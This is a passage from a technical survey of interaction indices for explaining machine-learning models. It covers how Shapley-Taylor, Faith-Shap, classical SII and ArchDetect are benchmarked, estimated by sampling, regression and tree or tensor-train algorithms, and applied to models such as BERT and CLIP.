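Researchers can test all this on functions whose interactions they know in advance. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) tested their method, Archipelago, this way in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* Archipelago's detector, ArchDetect, computes the discrete derivative of each pair in two contexts, one with all other features present and one with all of them absent, and ranks the pairs by the average of the two squared values.

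The benchmark has four functions of 40 features. Every feature is 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. Each function includes the sum of all 40 features, which adds no interactions. The first function also contains products of pairs. The other three contain AND terms, which are 1 if certain features have the required values and −1 otherwise. Some of these terms require features to be absent, meaning at their baseline value of −1.

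The score is the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen interacting pair above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Interactions in the function | Classical SII | STII | ArchDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products of two features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two ANDs of 20 present features, with ten in common | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| An AND of 20 absent and an AND of 20 present features, with ten in common | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
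| An AND of two present and one absent feature, and an AND of 20 present features | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

The scores in the first row are perfect because that row is the exact case for k = 2. Every context gives the same discrete derivative, so a single sample is enough.

Tsang and colleagues say the other methods scored low because they were not designed to detect these interactions, but the exact indices do detect them. In the second function, a pair inside one AND has a classical index of 2/19 and an STII of 2/190. Pairs inside both ANDs get twice these values, and all other pairs get zero. Ranking pairs by either index would give an AUC of 1.0, and the same is true of the last two functions if we rank by absolute value. The low scores must therefore come from how the experiment estimated the indices.

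The main text doesn't state how many samples the estimates used, but the reported STII scores are very close to those expected from 20 random orderings of the features. In each ordering, an AND of 20 present features produces a non-zero derivative only for the last two of them to arrive, which are one of 190 pairs. An AND of 20 absent features produces one for every pair that includes the first of them to arrive, or 19 of the 190. With 20 orderings, the expected AUCs are about 0.56, 0.77 and 0.56.

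The scores for the classical index look as if the contexts were sampled by including each other feature with probability 1/2, rather than with the index's own weights. Under that scheme, the 18 remaining members of a long AND are all present in only about one in 262,000 contexts. The method would then find only the three pairs in the short AND, and its expected scores would be 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, exactly as reported. With the index's own weights, even one context per pair should give about 0.53 on the second function. This is an inference from the scores, but it fits all six.

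The benchmark therefore shows that careless sampling misses large ANDs, but not that the indices rank interactions badly. It also favors ArchDetect, because the long ANDs switch on in the two contexts that ArchDetect examines. On a majority function of five features, every pair has a derivative of zero in both contexts, so ArchDetect would find no interactions.

Bordt and von Luxburg ran a related test with checkerboard functions, whose output is 0 or 1 depending on the color of the square that the input falls in. When the data are uniform, a checkerboard in k dimensions contains a single interaction of order k and no lower-order ones. They estimated interactions of every order among ten features, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for each value of v. They could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-feature interaction, but estimating it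 precisely would have required far too many samples. With too few samples, the estimates also contained lower-order interactions that the function doesn't have. The seven-feature coefficient adds and subtracts 128 averages, so if their errors are independent, its error is about 11 times that of one average.

### Interactions and the effects of groups

Tsang and colleagues also compared the methods on a sentiment model, using human ratings of phrases as the reference. Among each method's most extreme scores, the correlation with the ratings was −0.02 for the classical index, 0.29 for STII and 0.84 for ArchAttribute, the part of Archipelago that assigns scores. The comparison is not decisive, because ArchAttribute measures something different from the two indices. Its score for a set S is v(S) − v(∅), the sum of all the coefficients inside S, including those of single words.

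Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the score by 0.5 alone and by 0.7 together. Their combined effect is −0.7, but their interaction is +0.3, because the second word lowers the score by 0.3 less than it would alone. A person rating the phrase "bad, awful" gives it a negative score, which matches the sign of the combined effect. Tsang and colleagues consider the positive value uninterpretable. They are right for a reader who wants to know what the phrase contributes, but the comparison with human ratings doesn't show that the positive value is a wrong measure of interaction.

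The same disagreement appears in an example in an appendix to the preprint of *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020). The model contains the term ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1), and the proposed axiom assigns the whole term to the pair of features. The classical index and STII instead assign the discrete derivative. At x₁ = 2 and x₃ = 3 with a baseline of zero, this is 6 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 0, because the ReLU is linear at all four points. Although the formula combines the two features, v contains no interaction between them, so zero is the correct value for v. When k is high enough, a user can also get the group's effect from an efficient index by summing the terms within the group.

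### Can one number per set represent an interaction?

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) objects more basically to using a single number to describe an interaction. It argues that signed pair scores combine three things: what a feature contributes whatever else is present, what it duplicates, and what it contributes only in combination. Its main example is the XOR of three binary features, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, with absent features replaced by random bits.

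Unless all three features are present, the average output is 1/2. The only nonzero coefficient besides the constant is therefore the triple's, which is 1/2 or −1/2 depending on the input. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that indices fail on this function in one of two ways. STII, Faith-Shap and the corrected SII at high order assign zero to every pair, which hides the interaction. The classical index and the corrected SII of order 2 assign 1/4 or −1/4 to every pair, which makes the three-way interaction look like an interaction between pairs.

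The order of the explanation matters more here than the choice of index. In the table above, an explanation of order 2 gives each pair ±1/4 under Faith-Shap and ±1/6 under STII, so both indices show the interaction. At order 3, both give the pairs zero and the triple ±1/2, and the triple's value alone is enough to reproduce v on all eight subsets.

The result also depends on the random bits. With a baseline of zero and all three features equal to 1, the coefficients are 1 for each feature, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple. Aghilar and colleagues say that their theorem is not a universal impossibility result, although they write in their abstract that pair scores "fundamentally conflate" the three mechanisms.

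Their alternative gives each feature three numbers based on its gain, the amount by which adding the feature reduces the model's prediction error:

- Uniqueness is the smallest gain in any context.
- Redundancy is the gain in the empty context minus the smallest gain.
- Synergy is the largest gain minus the gain in the empty context.

For XOR, each feature gets 0, 0 and 1/2, which correctly identifies pure synergy. But the three numbers don't show which features interact. If a model adds one XOR of features 1, 2 and 3 to another of features 4, 5 and 6, every feature has the same profile at an input of all ones. Exchanging features 3 and 4 changes the model but none of the profiles. STII of order 3 distinguishes the two models.

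The objection is stronger for interactions whose sign depends on the context. For a pair in the three-feature majority function, the classical index averages discrete derivatives of 1 and −1 to zero. Aghilar and colleagues record the largest positive and the largest negative value separately for each pair. Here that gives 1 and 1, showing both the synergy and the redundancy. The coefficients show both too, but for a majority of 20 features this requires coefficients of very high order, and two numbers per pair are much easier to read.

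Extremes also have a weakness, which is that a single context can determine them. In the teamwork game for 11 people with p = 0.1, the discrete derivative is −0.1 in 502 of the 512 contexts. Its maximum is 1.9, in the empty context, and its minimum is −1.1, in contexts of one person. Applied to the payoffs, the pair measure would indicate both strong synergy and strong redundancy, but neither number would describe a team of ordinary size.

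## Computing the indices and using them on trained models

For small functions, the indices can be computed directly by evaluating v on every subset and applying the formulas. With a trained model, each subset requires a separate run. At ten milliseconds per run, a single explanation would take about three hours with 20 features and about four months with 30. Researchers therefore usually estimate the indices from a sample of subsets, and some indices are easier to estimate than others.

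### Which terms are expensive

For 20 features, there are 210 terms at order 2 and 1,350 at order 3. For 1,000 features, there are 500,500 and about 167 million, so even storing the result becomes a problem.

Some terms need very few calls to the model. Under STII, every term below order k is a Möbius coefficient, which depends only on the model's values on subsets of fewer than k features. For 20 features, 21 calls give all the single-feature terms when k = 2, and 211 calls give all the single-feature and pair terms when k = 3. Even for 100 features, 5,051 calls give the exact coefficients of all pairs.

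The terms of order k are harder to compute because they depend on contexts of every size, as do nearly all terms in the classical index and Faith-Shap. However, Tsai and colleagues point out that if v has no nonzero coefficients above some low order, the exact values take only polynomial time to compute. With 20 features and no interactions larger than triples, 1,351 calls to v determine every coefficient, and all of the indices follow by linearity. But users rarely know in advance the highest order of interaction in a trained model.

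### Sampling orderings

STII is defined as an average over all n! orderings, so we can estimate it by averaging over a random sample of them, as Dhamdhere and colleagues note.

For "not very good" at order 2, the first draw might be "very, not, good". The pair "not" and "good" then has "very" as its context, and its discrete derivative is −1.1. The other two pairs include "very", the first word drawn, so their contexts are empty and their derivatives are 0 for "not" and "very" and 0.3 for "very" and "good". A second draw, "good, not, very", gives −1.0 for "not" and "good", −0.1 for "not" and "very", and 0.3 for "very" and "good". The averages after two draws are −1.05, −0.05 and 0.30, compared with exact values of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.27.

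Efficiency holds in every ordering, so the pair values in each draw sum to exactly −0.8. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the sample is large enough.

One ordering gives a derivative for every pair, and many of these derivatives use the same subsets. For 15 words, computing the 105 derivatives separately would take 420 model calls, but they involve only 121 different subsets. Interactions among many words are still hard to estimate. If the model is an AND of all 15 words, each ordering gives 1 to one pair and 0 to the other 104. It would take about 10,400 orderings to estimate each pair's share of 1/105 with a standard error of 10% of that share. Running the model on all 32,768 subsets would take fewer calls.

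Orderings also work for the classical index, but each one gives fewer derivatives. The two members of a pair must act as one player, so an ordering of all the features can be used only for pairs that are next to each other in it. An ordering of 15 words therefore gives derivatives for 14 pairs and requires calling the model on 30 different subsets. Each derivative takes almost twice as many calls as under STII.

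Errors in the pair values also carry over to the main effects of the corrected SII, because computing each main effect involves subtracting half of every pair value that includes the feature. With 15 words and independent errors of about 0.03 per pair, the subtraction alone adds an error of about 0.06 to each main effect. The single-word terms of STII have no sampling error.

### Regression for Faith-Shap

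Faith-Shap is the solution of a regression, so the natural way to estimate it is to run the same regression on a sample of subsets. Tsai and colleagues draw subsets with probability proportional to the Shapley weights μ(s), run the model on each one, and find the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. This sum is unweighted because subsets with higher weights are already sampled more often. The two constraints still apply, so the fit is exact for the empty set and the full input.

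For 15 words at order 2, the polynomial has 121 coefficients, and the constraints leave 119 of them free. Each call adds one equation involving every word and pair in the subset, so a subset of ten words provides information about 55 terms at once.

The sampling probabilities are not ideal, because many draws repeat earlier ones. With 15 words, a third of the draws fall on the 30 subsets that contain one word or 14. *PolySHAP* recommends choosing the subset size uniformly, so that only a seventh of the draws fall on those subsets, and weighting the regression to correct for the change. This choice comes from leverage scores, which measure how much each subset can influence the fit.

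*PolySHAP* also proves that if enough subsets are sampled by leverage scores, the weighted squared error of the estimated polynomial is, with high probability, at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. The required number of subsets grows slightly faster than the number of coefficients. The theorem covers Faith-Shap, because Faith-Shap's polynomial has a term for every set of up to k features. If v has order k or lower, the smallest possible error is zero, so the sampled regression recovers the coefficients exactly.

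### The run-time comparison

Tsai and colleagues compared the estimators on two trained models. The first was BERT, a language model, which classified IMDB movie reviews with 82% accuracy using only the first two sentences of each. For the test, they chose 50 reviews of 15 words and removed from the text any word absent from the subset. The second model was an XGBoost ensemble of decision trees, trained on data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. It used 17 features and was 90.5% accurate.

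Both inputs are small enough that Tsai and colleagues could run the model on every subset, which gave them the exact values. They counted how many model calls each method needed before the average squared error of the pair terms fell below 0.001. The percentages in the table are the number of calls as a share of all subsets.

| Index | Estimator | Reviews, 15 words | Bank data, 17 features |
|---|---|---|---|
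| Faith-Shap | Regression with a penalty | 887 (2.7%) | 894 (0.7%) |
| STII | Random orderings | 2,781 (8.5%) | 7,368 (5.6%) |
| Classical SII | Random orderings | 3,960 (12.1%) | 10,422 (8.0%) |

Faith-Shap needed about a third as many calls as STII on the reviews and about an eighth as many on the bank data. But each row combines an index with an estimator, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The regression also had an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the coefficients' absolute values to the error and pushes small coefficients to zero. This reduces noise when few interactions matter but biases the result, so even a regression on all subsets would give values slightly different from Faith-Shap.

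The penalty should help most on Tsai and colleagues' synthetic functions, where Faith-Shap also needed the fewest calls. In one set, each function had 70 features and 30 products of at most five features. At most 300 of the 2,415 pairs of features can appear together in a product, so at least 2,115 of the correct pair values (about 88%) are zero.

The error threshold is also easier to meet for an index with small values. For an AND of 15 features, each pair gets 1/14 under the classical index, 1/40 under Faith-Shap and 1/105 under STII. An estimator that returned zero for every pair would meet the threshold for Faith-Shap and STII, but not for the classical index. Scale can't explain Faith-Shap's advantage over STII, though, because STII's values are smaller. Faith-Shap also did best when Tsai and colleagues counted how many of the ten strongest interactions each method found, a measure that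 doesn't depend on the scale of the values.

The comparison leaves out the single-feature terms. STII would have won on those, since it needs only 16 calls to compute them all exactly for 15 words. The table therefore doesn't compare complete explanations, which matters to users who need both kinds of terms.

### Exact values for tree ensembles

Some models allow exact computation without running through all subsets. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* gives an algorithm that does this for ensembles of decision trees. It extends earlier work by Zern and colleagues on the classical index.

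With a fixed baseline, a split in a tree matters only if the input and the baseline fall on different sides of it. To reach a particular leaf, some features must therefore be present and others absent. Suppose that a leaf has the output c and requires feature 1 to be present and features 2 and 3 to be absent. Its contribution to v is

c·x₁(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) = c·(x₁ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)

The right-hand side is a sum of AND functions, whose shares we already know. For the first two features, the classical index is −c + c/2 = −c/2. Faith-Shap of order 2 gives the same value, while STII gives −c + c/3 = −2c/3. Summing over all leaves and trees gives the exact index for the ensemble.

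A leaf that requires many features to be absent produces very many AND functions. But AND functions of the same size that contain a given pair all give it the same share, so the algorithm only needs to count the functions of each size. Its running time for one pair is proportional to the number of nodes in the ensemble.

Two features can interact in a tree only if they occur together on a path from the root to a leaf, so most pairs need no calculation. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, but a tree with 64 leaves and a depth of six has at most 960 pairs that share a path.

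The same algorithm computes the classical, Banzhaf and chaining indices, STII, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, because only the shares change between indices. Users therefore have no computational reason to prefer one of these indices over another for tree ensembles.

### Fitting a substitute model

The tree algorithm also helps estimate indices for other kinds of models. ProxySHAP, the estimator introduced in the same paper, runs the original model on a sample of subsets and trains an XGBoost ensemble to predict the results from which features are present. It then computes the exact index of the ensemble and uses it as an estimate for the original model.

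The estimate is only as good as the ensemble. ProxySHAP can correct it by estimating the index of the residual, the difference between v and the ensemble's prediction. By linearity, adding the two indices gives the index of v. The correction relies on the fact that an index is a weighted sum of the values v(T):

I_S(v) = Σ_T w_S(T) v(T) ≈ (1/m) Σ_i w_S(T_i) v(T_i) / p(T_i)

where the T_i are m sampled subsets and p(T) is the probability of drawing T. For the correction, the residual takes the place of v. Every call contributes to the estimate for every set S, so researchers call this maximum sample reuse. SHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, applies the same idea directly to v.

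The drawback is noise, because an interaction is a small difference between large numbers and the sampled terms cancel only on average. For the classical index of a pair among 20 features, the paper's variance formula allows a standard error of up to 0.17 times the largest absolute output after 2,000 calls. If the ensemble leaves only small residuals, the error shrinks accordingly. But the variance bound grows in proportion to n^(k−1) for interactions of order k, so the correction can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias.

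The paper therefore recommends the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is much larger than n^(k−1). For triples among 100 features, this means far more than 10,000 calls. A theoretical advantage of the corrected estimate is that it becomes exact once the sample includes all subsets.

In tests on 54 datasets, including tables, images, text and molecular graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier methods, often by several orders of magnitude. The strongest competitor was ProxySPEX when there were few model calls, and KernelSHAP-IQ, which fits the classical index by regression, when there were many. The paper acknowledges that the tabular tests may favor ProxySHAP, because the model to be explained was often a tree ensemble too, but ProxySHAP also did better on transformers, graph neural networks and other models that are not trees. These results concern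 the classical and Banzhaf interaction indices, so they don't show how accurately ProxySHAP estimates STII or Faith-Shap.

A further test used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Each input had 60 to 72 features, consisting of image patches and pieces of text, which was too many to compute exact values. Faith-Banzhaf indices of order 2 were estimated for 200 image–caption pairs, and the explanations were tested by measuring how the score changed as their highest-ranked features were inserted or deleted. ProxySHAP did better than both ProxySPEX and the regression originally developed for this task. The correction made the computation take about ten times as long and did not improve the explanations.

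ProxySPEX (2025) and the related SPEX (2025) target interactions in language models, whose inputs can be long. ProxySPEX also trains a tree ensemble on sampled subsets, but it extracts Fourier coefficients, the weights of v in the Walsh basis. A user can then convert them into other indices. In the worst case, the computation needed for the extraction grows exponentially with tree depth, so ProxySPEX keeps only part of the result. It does not correct for errors in the ensemble.

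Keeping only a few coefficients works well if most of the others are close to zero, and whether they are depends on the basis. An AND of ten features has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, but in the Walsh basis it has 1,024, each with an absolute value of 1/1,024. A method that keeps only the largest Walsh coefficients could therefore miss this interaction entirely.

The ProxySHAP experiments use shapiq, an open-source library for Shapley interactions that collects many of these estimators. Such software offers several indices, so publications should report the index and order as well as the estimator.

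### Shapley values from a polynomial fit

*PolySHAP* fits interactions only to improve its estimates of the Shapley values, which it recovers by splitting each interaction equally among its members. It doesn't report the interactions themselves, despite its connection to Faith-Shap. Adding interactions made the estimates more accurate in the paper's experiments.

The paper also explains why a common sampling trick works. KernelSHAP, the standard regression for Shapley values, becomes more accurate if each sampled subset S comes with its complement N∖S. *PolySHAP* proves that this paired version gives exactly the same Shapley values as a polynomial of order 2 fitted to the same subsets. We can see the reason by rewriting the product for a pair:

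x_i x_j = ½x_i + ½x_j − ½·[exactly one of i and j is present]

The last term has the same value for S and its complement. The linear part, measured from half the total, changes sign between the two. In a sample of such pairs, the two parts are uncorrelated, so leaving out the last term doesn't change the linear coefficients.

Paired KernelSHAP therefore returns Shapley values that already account for pairwise interactions, but it does not return the interactions themselves. To recover them, the user has to fit the pair terms to the same data, which needs no further model calls if the sample is large enough.

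### Exact STII with tensor trains

In *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, Hasegawa and Okada (2025) avoid sampling for a different class of models. They assume that the model and the background data are both tensor trains. A tensor train stores a table of 2^n values as a chain of small matrices. Each feature has one matrix for when it is present and another for when it is absent, and multiplying the matrices that match S gives v(S).

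This format can be very compact. For the majority function of 20 features, the chain only has to count the features present so far, up to ten, so 11 × 11 matrices are enough even though the function has interactions of very high order.

Hasegawa and Okada prove that the weights of STII also form a tensor train for any fixed order. Computing a term then means multiplying chains of matrices, which takes time proportional to log² n with enough parallel processors. For general tensor networks, which can connect the pieces in any pattern, they show that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

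Hasegawa and Okada's result separates the work of computing the index from the work of representing the model. But the matrices can grow exponentially with the number of features, and converting a trained network into a tensor train may be the hardest step. They also give one formula for the weights of all sets of up to k features, but it is correct only for sets of exactly k. For a single feature at order 2, it gives twice the Shapley value instead of v({i}) − v(∅). The mistake has little practical effect because the terms for smaller sets need few calls.

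| Method | What it returns | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random orderings | STII or classical SII | Many calls for large interactions |
| Constrained regression | Faith-Shap | Number of coefficients to fit |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | Classical SII | Number of coefficients to fit |
| Tree algorithm | All of the main indices, exactly | Tree ensembles only |
| ProxySHAP | The same indices, estimated | Accuracy of the substitute model |
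| ProxySPEX | Fourier coefficients, convertible to other indices | Interactions spread over many coefficients |
| PolySHAP | Shapley values only | No interactions in the output |
| Interaction Tensor SHAP | STII, exactly | Model and data must be tensor trains |

### Early applications of STII

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied STII to three trained models: a sentiment classifier, a random forest that predicts house prices, and a network that answers questions about a paragraph of text. They describe their contribution as mainly theoretical and use the models to illustrate the index. They expected the sentiment model to show negation and the question-answering model to show interactions between words in the question and matching words in the paragraph. For house prices, it is natural to look for substitutes, which are two features that each raise the price but together add less than the sum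 of their separate effects.

To keep the computation manageable, they first selected the features with the highest Shapley values or Integrated Gradients attributions, then applied the exact STII formula to those features alone. With six features, for example, this takes only 64 calls to the model.

The selection step can remove the interactions that a user is looking for. For example, all four features in (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) have a Shapley value of zero, so a selection based on Shapley values would give no grounds for keeping any of them.

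Selecting a subset of words also changes the index. Reducing a 20-word sentence to six words raises the weight of the empty context for each pair under STII from a tenth to a third. The analyst must also decide whether to keep the other 14 words in the sentence. If they stay, the "empty" context is a nearly complete sentence, and the single-word terms describe what each word adds to that sentence rather than what it does alone.

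For these applications, the main question about a pair is whether its interaction is positive or negative. The classical index, STII and Faith-Shap at order 2 all average the same discrete derivatives with positive weights, so they can disagree on the sign only if the derivative is positive in some contexts and negative in others. A user can look for such sign changes by evaluating the derivative in a sample of contexts, which takes four calls per context.

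### Interactions in movie reviews

Tsai and colleagues also applied Faith-Shap to the BERT model for movie reviews, using order 2 with 4,000 sampled subsets per review. The table shows some of the strongest interactions. A positive interaction raises the predicted probability that the review is favorable.

| Words | Predicted sentiment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| never, forgot | Positive | 0.818 |
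| only, good | Negative | −0.375 |
| headache, instead | Negative | 0.396 |
| appalling, waste | Negative | 0.357 |
| blown, away | Positive | 0.283 |

"Never" and "forgot" each have a negative value alone, but the pair has a large positive one. So the model, like a reader, doesn't treat "never forgot" as the sum of its parts. "Only" and "good" show the opposite pattern: each is positive alone, but their interaction is negative.

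The values for "headache" and "instead" are positive because each word lowers the prediction, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. Tsai and colleagues interpret this as overlap between the two words' contributions.

Part of that overlap may come from the output scale. The model predicts a probability, which cannot fall below zero. Suppose the probability starts at 0.5 and each of two negative words lowers the log-odds by 2.2, with no interaction on the log-odds scale. Either word alone lowers the probability to about 0.10, and both together lower it to about 0.01. The interaction on the probability scale is then 0.01 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.50, or about +0.31. With only these two words, the classical index, STII and Faith-Shap all give the same value on each scale, so choosing another index would not remove the effect.

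Tsai and colleagues report that the three indices captured similar interactions in the reviews and differed clearly only in the single-word terms. They consider these terms trivial under STII, and not comparable with the pair values under the classical index, because that index isn't efficient. The choice of index therefore affects their findings about individual words but has little effect on those about pairs such as "never forgot".

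On the same model, Integrated Hessians gave higher values to punctuation marks and to the interaction of words with themselves. This may be because the methods measure different things. Integrated Hessians follows a continuous path between the baseline and the input, while the other methods remove whole words.

### Interactions by context size

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of networks. They split the classical index of each pair by the number m of other features present, as Zhang and colleagues had proposed. For each m, they averaged the discrete derivative over contexts of m features, took the absolute value, and then averaged over pairs and inputs.

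Interaction strength followed a U-shaped curve. It was high when almost none or almost all of the other features were present, and much lower when about half were. Deng and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers, language models such as BERT, and networks for three-dimensional shapes and tabular data. It appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and remained stable afterwards. They conclude that networks have difficulty learning interactions that depend on a medium-sized context.

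Their explanation is that medium sizes allow many more contexts. For a pair among n features, there are C(n − 2, m) contexts of size m. If the training signals from these contexts point in different directions, they largely cancel. Under the assumption that the signals average to zero, Deng and colleagues prove that the learning strength is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

This curve is lopsided. With ten features, the predicted strength in the largest context is a ninth of that in the empty context. To match the measured curves, they also had to use a smaller effective number of features than the inputs have. They justify this by arguing that what networks learn is redundant.

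However, the U-shape can also arise from the way they measure strength. They average the derivatives before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative values cancel, and medium sizes have the most values to average. If v is a table of independent random numbers, for example, the discrete derivatives are equally large on average at every context size. But with ten features, their average over the 70 contexts of size four is typically only about an eighth as large as the derivative in the empty context, which produces a pronounced U-shape without any learning. Real networks are not random tables, but the example shows that a low value at medium sizes could mean either weak interactions or strong ones whose signs vary. Averaging the absolute values of the individual derivatives would distinguish the two.

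Deng and colleagues also trained networks to rely more on certain context sizes. Networks that emphasized small contexts generalized better and were harder to fool with small changes to the input. Those that emphasized large contexts fitted the training data better and relied more on the overall structure of an image. The method doesn't fully isolate a range of sizes. When it targets contexts containing 30 to 70 of 100 features, the formula places about 41% of the weight on smaller contexts.

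The U-shaped curve doesn't depend on the choice of index, because the indices differ only in how they combine the values for different m. The formula that Deng and colleagues use to link these values to the model's output is STII of order 2. The choice of index does affect how much weight each end of the curve gets in a pair's value. The table shows these weights for a pair in a 20-word sentence.

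| Index for pairs | 0 or 1 other words | 2 to 16 other words | 17 or 18 other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical SII | 10.5% | 78.9% | 10.5% |
| STII, order 2 | 19.5% | 78.9% | 1.6% |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 4.1% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Banzhaf interaction | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

In a network with a strong U-shape, many pairs would therefore look weaker under Faith-Shap or the Banzhaf index than under the classical index. STII would mostly reflect interactions in nearly empty inputs and would capture almost none of those that appear only when the sentence is nearly complete.
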